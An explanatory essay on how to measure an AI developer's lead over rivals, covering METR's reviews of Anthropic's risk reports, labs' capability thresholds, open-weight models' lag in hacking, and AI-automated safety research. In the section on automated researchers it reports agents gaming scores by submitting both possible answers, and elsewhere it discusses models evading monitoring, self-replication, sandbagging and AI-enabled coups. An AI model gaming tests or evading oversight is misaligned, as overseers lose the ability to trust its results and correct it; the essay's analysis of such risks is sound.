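Anthropic wrote in July that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In its August risk report, the company said that leading indicators showed its progress speeding up by less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to a private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers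 at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

METR then examined Anthropic's progress up to October and estimated that its pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's range for the speedup was about 1.3 to 3. That range includes values on both sides of the threshold of 2, so the estimate is too uncertain to establish whether Anthropic crossed it.

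On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In a report published a day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it only expects. Allowing this makes sense because an acceleration can be seen in finished models only after it has happened.

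But even after the determination, outsiders cannot tell whether a lead would now oblige Anthropic to wait. Its promise to delay applies when it has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and in the filing it didn't say which future models it had in mind or when it expected them. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

Outsiders can't check the determination either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic replies that the redacted information is confidential and could speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable, since details of how a company automates its research could help rivals do the same. But it also means that a developer will find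 it hard to prove a lead in AI research without losing some of that lead.

### METR's review of the February report

METR had raised more basic problems earlier in the year. In its February 2026 risk report, which then covered Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that this model and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged that the report did not adequately support it, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

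Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because it could not easily replace entry-level researchers at the company. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it concluded that the risk in those fields was low too. The claim about entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work.

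The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer, though the two estimates imply very different risks. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

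Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But Anthropic told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Still, contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could only move the result toward lower risk. Employees could also see from the survey's title which safety decision their answers would inform, and the questions in its main table were about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

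METR also disputed the inference that risk is low if AI cannot fill entry-level jobs. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction of the research. Such systems could speed up progress enormously without fully automating the work, and a company that watched only for full replacement of its staff would miss the speedup.

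METR accepted that the risk was very low, relying on evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research.

Anthropic has since dealt with some of the criticisms. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the survey. The doubled-pace test in the July policy covers acceleration without full automation, and the August report used leading indicators of progress, which METR had recommended. These changes make a lead in AI research easier to detect, although the dispute over the factor of 1.97 shows that better evidence doesn't always produce a clear answer.

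### Dangers that arrive earlier

Anthropic had assumed that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing how far AI had come in each field. In its policy, Anthropic says that AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than other fields. The first reason supports the assumption, but Anthropic gives no data for it. The second explains why Anthropic tests AI research, but not why the danger would appear there first.

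Even if the assumption is correct, it concerns only automated research. A model can help a criminal use existing knowledge long before it can replace a team of scientists. Anthropic, for example, limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking skills, but did not declare the research threshold met until November, and even then relied on expectations about later models. During those seven months, measuring a lead only by that threshold would have missed a danger that Anthropic was already acting on.

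In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that the August report leaves cyber risks out of its core list of threats. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to belong there, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice.

Anthropic can reply that it has never relied on the research threshold alone. It promises safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons no matter how far ahead it is, and it handles less severe risks through other policies. It also says it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger milder versions of the same precautions. Those measures can make Anthropic's own models safer, but they don't cover its rivals' models. A rival may be months from releasing a model that lets amateurs break into hospital computer systems, even if it is years from automating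 its own research.

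## The case for counting each dangerous capability separately

Breaking into a hospital's computers takes hacking skill, while making a biological weapon takes laboratory knowledge, and a model can have one without the other. If catastrophes result from particular abilities like these, a developer has a separate lead for each danger. It might be a year ahead of every careless rival in biology but only a month ahead in hacking. Its average lead would then be six and a half months, but waiting six months would be unsafe because a careless rival could catch up in hacking after one.

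OpenAI's models reached dangerous levels in different fields at different times. OpenAI rates the dangerous abilities of its models, and "High" is its second-highest level. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), ChatGPT Agent reached High for biology in July 2025. On a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which players search practice systems for hidden text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December, OpenAI was still preparing for models that might reach High in cyber. A rival's lag in biology would have been a poor guide to its lag in hacking, where OpenAI's score had nearly tripled in three months.

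### Three developers' lists

The largest developers already list dangers separately in their safety policies. The table simplifies the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. All three companies also have thresholds for automated AI research.

| Danger | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
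|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create highly dangerous new ones, or completes the work without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | First level: significantly helps people with basic technical training make weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Second level: replaces the rare experts needed for new weapons |
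| Cyber | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically. Critical: does so for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Autonomy | None yet, but under study | Is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | Has enough access and independence that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |

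The companies largely agree about biology. OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between helping beginners make known weapons and helping experts make new ones. Anthropic's higher level covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches that level if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

They disagree more about cyber. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it, yet in June 2026 Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require developers to test for four kinds of risk, including offensive hacking. It described all four as severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Outside the policy, Anthropic has safeguards against hacking, but by its own argument to governments, cyber seems to belong in the policy too.

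Autonomy is the hardest dangerous capability to turn into a threshold. OpenAI treats long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, as a research topic. But if a model has reached the High threshold for another dangerous capability, OpenAI requires a report on the safeguards against the model itself causing harm. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how people use a model. The same model might cross it inside an AI company, where it can affect how its successors are trained, but not in a shop's customer service department.

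These differences make it hard to work out a lead from the companies' announcements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026, that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cyber. Anthropic could not have made an equivalent announcement about any model, however good at hacking, because its policy has no such level. Comparing the two companies' models requires giving them the same tests.

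### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's framework also treats each danger separately when the company loses its lead in one. Under section 4.3, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if another developer produces or releases a system that has High or Critical capability in any one of OpenAI's three tracked categories and lacks comparable safeguards. The categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The rival's general performance doesn't matter. OpenAI may then adjust its requirements only "in that capability area", so a rival's careless release in biology would not allow it to weaken its protections against hacking.

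Suppose OpenAI's filters stop most people who ask its model for help with a weapon. If those people can get the same help from a rival's model, the filters prevent little harm, but they still cost money and block some legitimate scientists. The problem is clearest when the rival's model is open-weight, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

Fortune (2025) summarised the change as OpenAI being willing to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause covers Critical systems, but OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce publicly that it is doing so, and remain more protective than the rival.

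The last condition, that safeguards be more protective than the rival's, is weak if the rival has none, because almost any safeguard would meet it. The condition about overall risk limits the clause more, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. A second careless developer also gives attackers another model to try if the first one doesn't work, so the harm may increase even when the first model is already available.

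Google follows similar reasoning without a separate clause. When it decides whether the risk of misuse, such as help with weapons or hacking, is low enough to release a model, it considers whether other public models are equally capable and have few protections. If so, it regards the added risk from its own release as probably low. Google doesn't list rivals' models among the factors in deciding how to contain a model that speeds up AI research. That makes sense, because a rival's model doesn't make Google's own model less likely to escape control inside Google.

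Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse don't depend on what its competitors do. But Anthropic can use its competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead with a model when the risk across the industry is high. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

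### How far behind open-weight models are in hacking

Cyber is the dangerous capability with the best public measurements of a lead. In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 tasks that each tested a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or analysing software without its source code. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty,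 including the hardest.

The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers. AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had to plan and carry out the attack by itself, and each step depended on earlier ones. AISI ran each model ten times and averaged how far it got. GLM-5.2 did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

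| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| 32-step attack | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

Open-weight models were previously further behind. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of six to ten months.

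One danger can therefore involve more than one lead. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the network attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The four-month figure is more relevant to a defender worried about criminals who use AI for individual steps. The seven-month figure is more relevant to attacks that an AI carries out alone, though AISI considers it weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

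A lag in months also doesn't measure differences in price. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28. Once an open-weight model offered the older level of skill, an attacker with a fixed budget could use it on many more targets.

The tests may understate what open-weight models can do, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. But the simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-defended company. This second problem affects the measured gap less directly than the first, because it need not change which closed model an open one resembles.

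### Preparation time and Mythos Preview

AISI measures the gap to estimate how much preparation time defenders have. This time runs from the day they get access to a strong closed model to the day an open-weight model, or another unprotected model, catches up.

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the first access to Mythos Preview to organisations that secure the most critical software (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The public got models with safeguards that block most cyber work. These safeguards also interfere with some harmless programming, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

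Anthropic released Mythos Preview, and later the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the other model with an unusually large jump in AISI's tests. Anthropic was therefore the only company with this level of skill for at most a few weeks after its release. AISI did not rank the two models, so Mythos Preview may have kept a small advantage.

OpenAI's arrival mattered less to defenders because people could use GPT-5.5 only through OpenAI, which could monitor them and cut them off. If open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, one would reach the level closed models had in April between August and November 2026. The six-to-ten-month lag of 2025 would have moved that to between October 2026 and February 2027. Open-weight models seem to have come close to the faster schedule, since the lag Epoch AI reported in October puts them roughly at the level closed models reached in March or April.

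The head start was not long enough. On October 8, six months after the project began, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Models had made flaws easy to find, but people still had to confirm each one, write a repair and get users to install it. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software and the operators of power grids and water systems were short-handed even before AI added to their workload. Anthropic responded by offering free security scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to help infrastructure operators.

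Some defenders also started later than others. In the same week, Anthropic opened an expanded programme that lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, including a newer version of Mythos. A team that first got access that week had much less time than the original partners before open-weight models caught up. A developer that reports a single preparation time for all defenders will overstate how long most of them have had.

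### Biology

The biology data show clearly that models have improved, but much less clearly which developer is ahead. The simplest test in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, has more than 280 open-ended biology questions. People with PhDs in relevant subjects scored 38%, and the best models did up to 60% better, scoring about 61%. In other tests, models had to write a laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, or help when an experiment went wrong. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of the protocols worked.

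AISI also tested whether models help people without scientific training. Participants who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet, with a wide uncertainty range of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would correspond to about 54% of the group with AI. This experiment is closer to OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds than the test questions are, because both companies ask how much a model helps a beginner. But a beginner who writes a feasible protocol may still fail to carry it out in the laboratory.

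None of these results measures a lead in months. AISI publishes the best score so far on each test, not a ranking of developers, and it keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret to prevent misuse. It reports that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, but that figure comes from outside data on general performance. The July cyber study can't supply the missing figures either, because AISI warned against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities.

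Biology is also harder to test than hacking. An evaluator can build a practice network and see whether a model breaks in, but cannot let a model help build a weapon to see whether the weapon works. Evaluators have to test separate steps and estimate how much the model would help an attacker overall. Experiments with people in real laboratories provide better evidence, but they take so long that the models may be out of date by the time the results arrive. Repeating them for every rival's new model would take even longer.

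A month's lead is probably also less useful in biology than in cybersecurity. Software companies can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but protection against an outbreak depends on disease surveillance and stockpiles, and Anthropic notes that these take years to build. A developer with a six-month lead in biology could improve the filters on its own model in that time, but society could do little to prepare for a rival's model without them.

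### Autonomy

AISI measures autonomy partly by the length of the tasks a model can finish alone. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed more than 40%. On simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without being told to.

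METR publishes time horizons for many models, which lets readers compare developers on ordinary tasks. But unlike skill with pathogens, independence on ordinary tasks becomes dangerous when combined with other abilities. OpenAI warns, for example, that a model with both strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the systems that restrict and monitor it, which would also undermine the company's protections against every other danger.

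The danger also depends on what a model tends to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its discussion of harmful behaviour by the models themselves on eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. The others concern whether they have harmful tendencies, whether Anthropic would stop the harm, and whether it has considered the right scenarios. A rival's model could match Anthropic's in every test of autonomy and still be much more dangerous because the rival trained it badly or doesn't monitor it. A lead in autonomy therefore shows how soon others could have systems that act independently, but not how soon those systems will do harm.

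### When a lead is itself the danger

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar dispute that a longer lead over careless rivals is good for safety in every capability. Their paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025, argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Advanced AI systems could do that work instead, so a head of government or the leaders of an AI company could take control of a country with very few people on their side.

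One path they describe is exclusive access, in which only a small group has AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks useful for seizing power, including weapons development, military control, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Nobody else would have equally strong systems to detect or resist the plot. A longer lead in these abilities would give the group more time to act before others caught up.

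This argument is about future systems, and no developer has yet had such a lead. Anthropic's advantage in hacking in April 2026 was brief, and hacking alone would not be enough to run a country. But the argument affects what a developer should want from its lead. A developer that keeps a powerful ability to itself for a year while working on safeguards gives fewer criminals the chance to misuse it, but also gives its own leaders a year in which nobody can match them.

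Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing such abilities with several independent institutions that can check one another, and limiting what any individual can do with them. Project Glasswing also shared access, but for a different reason and with partners that Anthropic chose. Each additional organisation with access is another place from which a model's abilities could leak. The danger of misuse is therefore a reason to limit access to a few organisations, though not to only one, because that would increase the danger of a coup.

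The argument also produces a different list of dangers. None of the three companies' policies sets a threshold for strategic planning. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation but describes it as exploratory. A rival's progress in these abilities, or a developer's large lead in them, could easily go unnoticed.

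### Dangers that are not on the list

This approach can miss dangers that aren't on the list. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger that nobody knows how to measure fails this test however serious it is. So does a danger that builds up slowly but could in principle still be reversed, such as people gradually handing over decisions to AI systems they no longer understand.

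Developers do revise their lists. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating self-replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the early levels of that ability were dangerous enough to require them. In May 2026 it rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons. Google added lower thresholds in April 2026 to catch significant harms below its original thresholds. OpenAI keeps a second list of abilities that it studies but does not yet track, including sabotage of safeguards and deliberate underperformance on tests, so it can build on existing work if it adds one of them to its main list.

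Companies can be late to revise their frameworks, though. When OpenAI published its framework, it expected to update it before any of its models reached a Critical level. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It was still rewriting the framework 11 days later, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had tracked this danger since 2023, and it would presumably take longer to respond to one it had never considered.

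The stronger defence of a list is that developers have to build many safeguards for a particular capability. A filter that recognises questions about pathogens won't stop a request to break into a bank. Testers need to know what to look for, and defenders need to know what to repair. Because OpenAI had defined Critical cyber ability in advance, it could respond to Astra's results at once. It paused any internal work on the model that fell short of stricter security requirements, isolated the test environments and expanded its tests of the safeguards. It confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later and had released the model by September 4, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Anthropic has also delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic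 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

Some safeguards work against dangers nobody has identified. OpenAI also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training, and better protected the model's parameters against theft. Monitoring can reveal harmful behaviour that no test anticipated, and theft makes every danger worse. Constantin estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% more computing power. A developer can adopt these safeguards without knowing which danger comes next, but it can't work out how long it has before a rival's model poses that danger unless it knows what the danger is.

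## The case for counting the ability to do safety work

Safeguards take research to build, and AI systems can now do part of that research. This suggests judging a lead by how much safety work a developer can finish before a rival catches up. Suppose one developer has a six-month lead, and its models make its safety research 1.2 times as fast. Another has a three-month lead, but its models make its safety research three times as fast. The first can do the equivalent of 7.2 months of unaided research during its lead, while the second can do nine months' worth even though its lead is shorter.

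On this view, the capabilities to count are those that speed up safety work. They include skill at interpretability, alignment research (which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), testing models for dangerous behaviour, and securing models and computer networks against attack.

### Useful before it is uncontrollable

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI systems speed up the research that makes AI more capable, which produces still better systems. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can use safely can help make the next generation safe, which gives people more capable help with the generation after that. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop. Besides doing alignment research, AI could estimate risks, make the world's computers harder to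 hack and design ways to verify agreements to slow AI development.

If AI does the capabilities research while safety work still depends on people, those people will probably run out of time. In a follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls this combination a "recipe for disaster" unless safety needs little labour or developers hold back.

Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the range in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't disempower humanity, given the restrictions people have placed on them. A developer that pauses before this range uses its lead for research done mostly by people, while one that pauses after it has systems that could take over and must rely on them not trying to. Better restrictions widen the range because people can then use stronger systems safely.

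Carlsmith isn't sure that developers will benefit from a sweet spot. AI systems might become able to take over before they can help much with safety, or progress might be so fast that developers pass through the range almost immediately. Developers might also fail to get good safety work out of systems capable of it. It also isn't obvious that they should save all their caution for this range. Slowing down early could make it easier to slow down again later, and Carlsmith accepts that a plan to race now and brake at the last second deserves scepticism.

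Carlsmith's essay treats capability as a single quantity. One reader commented that this is an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. The simplification matters for measuring a lead because the sweet spot begins when systems become useful for safety work and ends when they become dangerous, and the two depend on different skills. If a developer's systems become dangerous at hacking before they become useful at alignment research, their general capability score won't show that the developer has missed the sweet spot. Carlsmith also worries that the skills needed for safety work will arrive much later than those needed to automate capabilities research.

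### How automation changes the cost of safety

The *safety tax* is the extra effort developers must put into safety to prevent serious harm from a technology. Progress in most technologies doesn't change anyone's ability to make this effort. Better solar panels, for example, don't help people do research or negotiate treaties. AI could help with both, so the size of the tax depends on which kind of research AI speeds up first.

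Suppose a developer divides its researchers equally between capabilities and safety, and this is just enough to keep its models safe. AI then makes the capabilities researchers six times as productive and the safety researchers twice as productive. To keep safety progress level with capabilities progress, the developer now needs three-quarters of its researchers to work on safety. If the speedups were reversed, a quarter would be enough. A lead makes it easier to assign a large share of researchers to safety, since the developer can move people away from capabilities without immediately losing first place.

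According to one analysis, the tax will probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately more intelligent than people. Systems about as intelligent as people can do smaller damage, such as hacking, but have few ways to threaten humanity as a whole. By the time AI is far more intelligent than people, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment. Between these stages, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and still poor at others.

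AI models may improve faster at capabilities research than at safety research, though the reverse is possible. Progress in capabilities is easier to measure, and good safety work may require philosophical judgement that capabilities research doesn't. A developer could therefore have its largest lead in AI research just when its models are least able to keep up with the safety work.

### A forecast for ten areas of research

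One forecaster tried to work out which areas of research AI will speed up tenfold first, so that a year brings as much progress as ten years would with current tools. The forecaster rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher rating means that the factor makes automation easier. The overall score is a weighted average, with these weights:

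- clear feedback on whether the work has succeeded: 2.5
- progress limited by labour instead of computing power: 2.5
- engineering instead of new insight: 1.5
- short tasks: 1
- companies' incentive to automate the work: 0.5
- low risk that AI systems sabotage it: 0.4
- plenty of data to train on: 0.2

The table gives the overall scores and the ratings for the two factors with the most weight.

| Area | Type | Clear feedback | Limited by labour | Overall |
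|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets models act as agents) | Capabilities | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.09 |
| Generating and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.22 |
| Post-training (refining a model after its main training) | Capabilities | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.93 |
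| AI control (preventing harm from models that may be untrustworthy) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.53 |
| Better methods for the main training | Capabilities | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors) | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.04 |

Capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21, so the forecaster expects most areas of capabilities research to speed up tenfold before most areas of safety research.

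Feedback makes the biggest difference. Researchers can train a model and run a benchmark to see whether it has become more capable, but they can't directly measure whether it would behave well if it had real power. Without the feedback factor, the averages would be almost equal, at 6.02 and 5.94. Capabilities research also involves more engineering, which suits current AI better than work that needs new insights.

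Computing power is the main factor in safety's favour. Alignment theory needs almost none, so a shortage of chips wouldn't hold back many AI theorists working at once. But the factor's weight would have to more than double to put safety ahead on average. The ratings are less solid than the arithmetic, because they combine the forecaster's own judgements with those of three AI chatbots. The forecaster spent about a week on the project and stressed how uncertain the results were.

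One commenter objected that AI systems may not be scheming (secretly working against their developers), in which case safety research might speed up as much as capabilities research. The forecaster had already halved the weight of this factor because of that uncertainty, and found that removing it entirely didn't change the conclusion.

The same reader also expected feedback in capabilities research to slow down. Once AI can do most tasks that take a week, researchers will have to test it on longer tasks to see whether a change has helped, or find a quicker substitute. Many safety experiments can still use short tasks. The forecaster was willing to defer to the reader on task length. This objection is more serious than the one about scheming because it weakens the factor that matters most.

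Another reader pointed out that some safety research can use a lot of mediocre work, unlike research on training models, where thousands of mediocre ideas would help nobody. Researchers who study AI control, for example, would benefit from thousands of crude examples of an AI inserting a back door into software. The forecaster agreed that this mattered but did not think it changed the overall result.

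### Experiments with AI safety researchers

Experiments in 2026 support the emphasis on feedback, since AI systems did best at safety research when a program could score their results. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. People will face a similar problem when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was

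gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

where the student is the strong model, the teacher is the weak one, and the best possible score is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent new methods rather than just tune existing ones.

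The agents' methods didn't always work in other settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they found the correct answers to some test questions by submitting both possible answers and checking which raised their score.

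A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They invented training methods, tried them on small open-weight models and received scores on several tests. The researchers kept another test hidden from the agents, and the top method for each failure improved the score on that test.

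The researchers also collected ideas about seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

The final test was closer to what a developer would want from AI during a pause. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared alignment training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it brought the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

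Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. The title of another version of the paper reflects this limit: *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). In the main experiment, each method needed only about 30 minutes of training, so the agents could try hundreds of ideas. Some failures may appear only when a model works independently for days, and testing solutions to those would take much longer. For this reason, Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

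AI agents were less successful at interpretability. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents a tool that breaks down the activity inside Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model, into 131,072 "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In each of 20 tasks, an agent had to find the best feature for a concept, such as the Portuguese language or tax filing.

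The best agent's features distinguished texts about a concept from other texts almost as well as features chosen by experts, scoring 92.9 against 98.9. A second test measured whether strengthening each feature made the model write more about the concept, and here the best agent scored 31.5 against the experts' 57.8. The agents could find activity that accompanied a concept, but they were much worse at finding activity that caused the model to express it, which a developer would need in order to change a model's behaviour.

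### Safety work that is hard to check

In much safety research, there is no known correct answer to check results against. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what individual parts of language models do. Its explanations seemed competitive with those that human researchers had published for six tasks.

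However, agreement with the experts was poor evidence that the agent could do research. Some of the published explanations were doubtful. Researchers had described one component as focusing on the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, that word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Claude also appeared to have memorised the published findings for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system that designed no experiments of its own did about as well as the agent.

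*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such problems are more common in alignment than in capabilities research. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model is trustworthy by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply about real situations. People often make these judgments badly. If developers train automated researchers on human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

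Evidence from several tests is also hard to combine. Suppose two safety tests each miss one dangerous model in ten. Both will miss only one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but may miss as many as one in ten if they have the same blind spot. Copies of one AI model are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand favourable results from them may be much weaker evidence than they appear.

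Bowkis and colleagues worry that a developer could become confident in a dangerous model this way, even if its AI researchers weren't trying to deceive anyone. A developer with a lead might then end its pause early because it believed the work was finished. Models that produce safety research quickly would make this more likely if people couldn't check the results as quickly.

### The overlap with capabilities research

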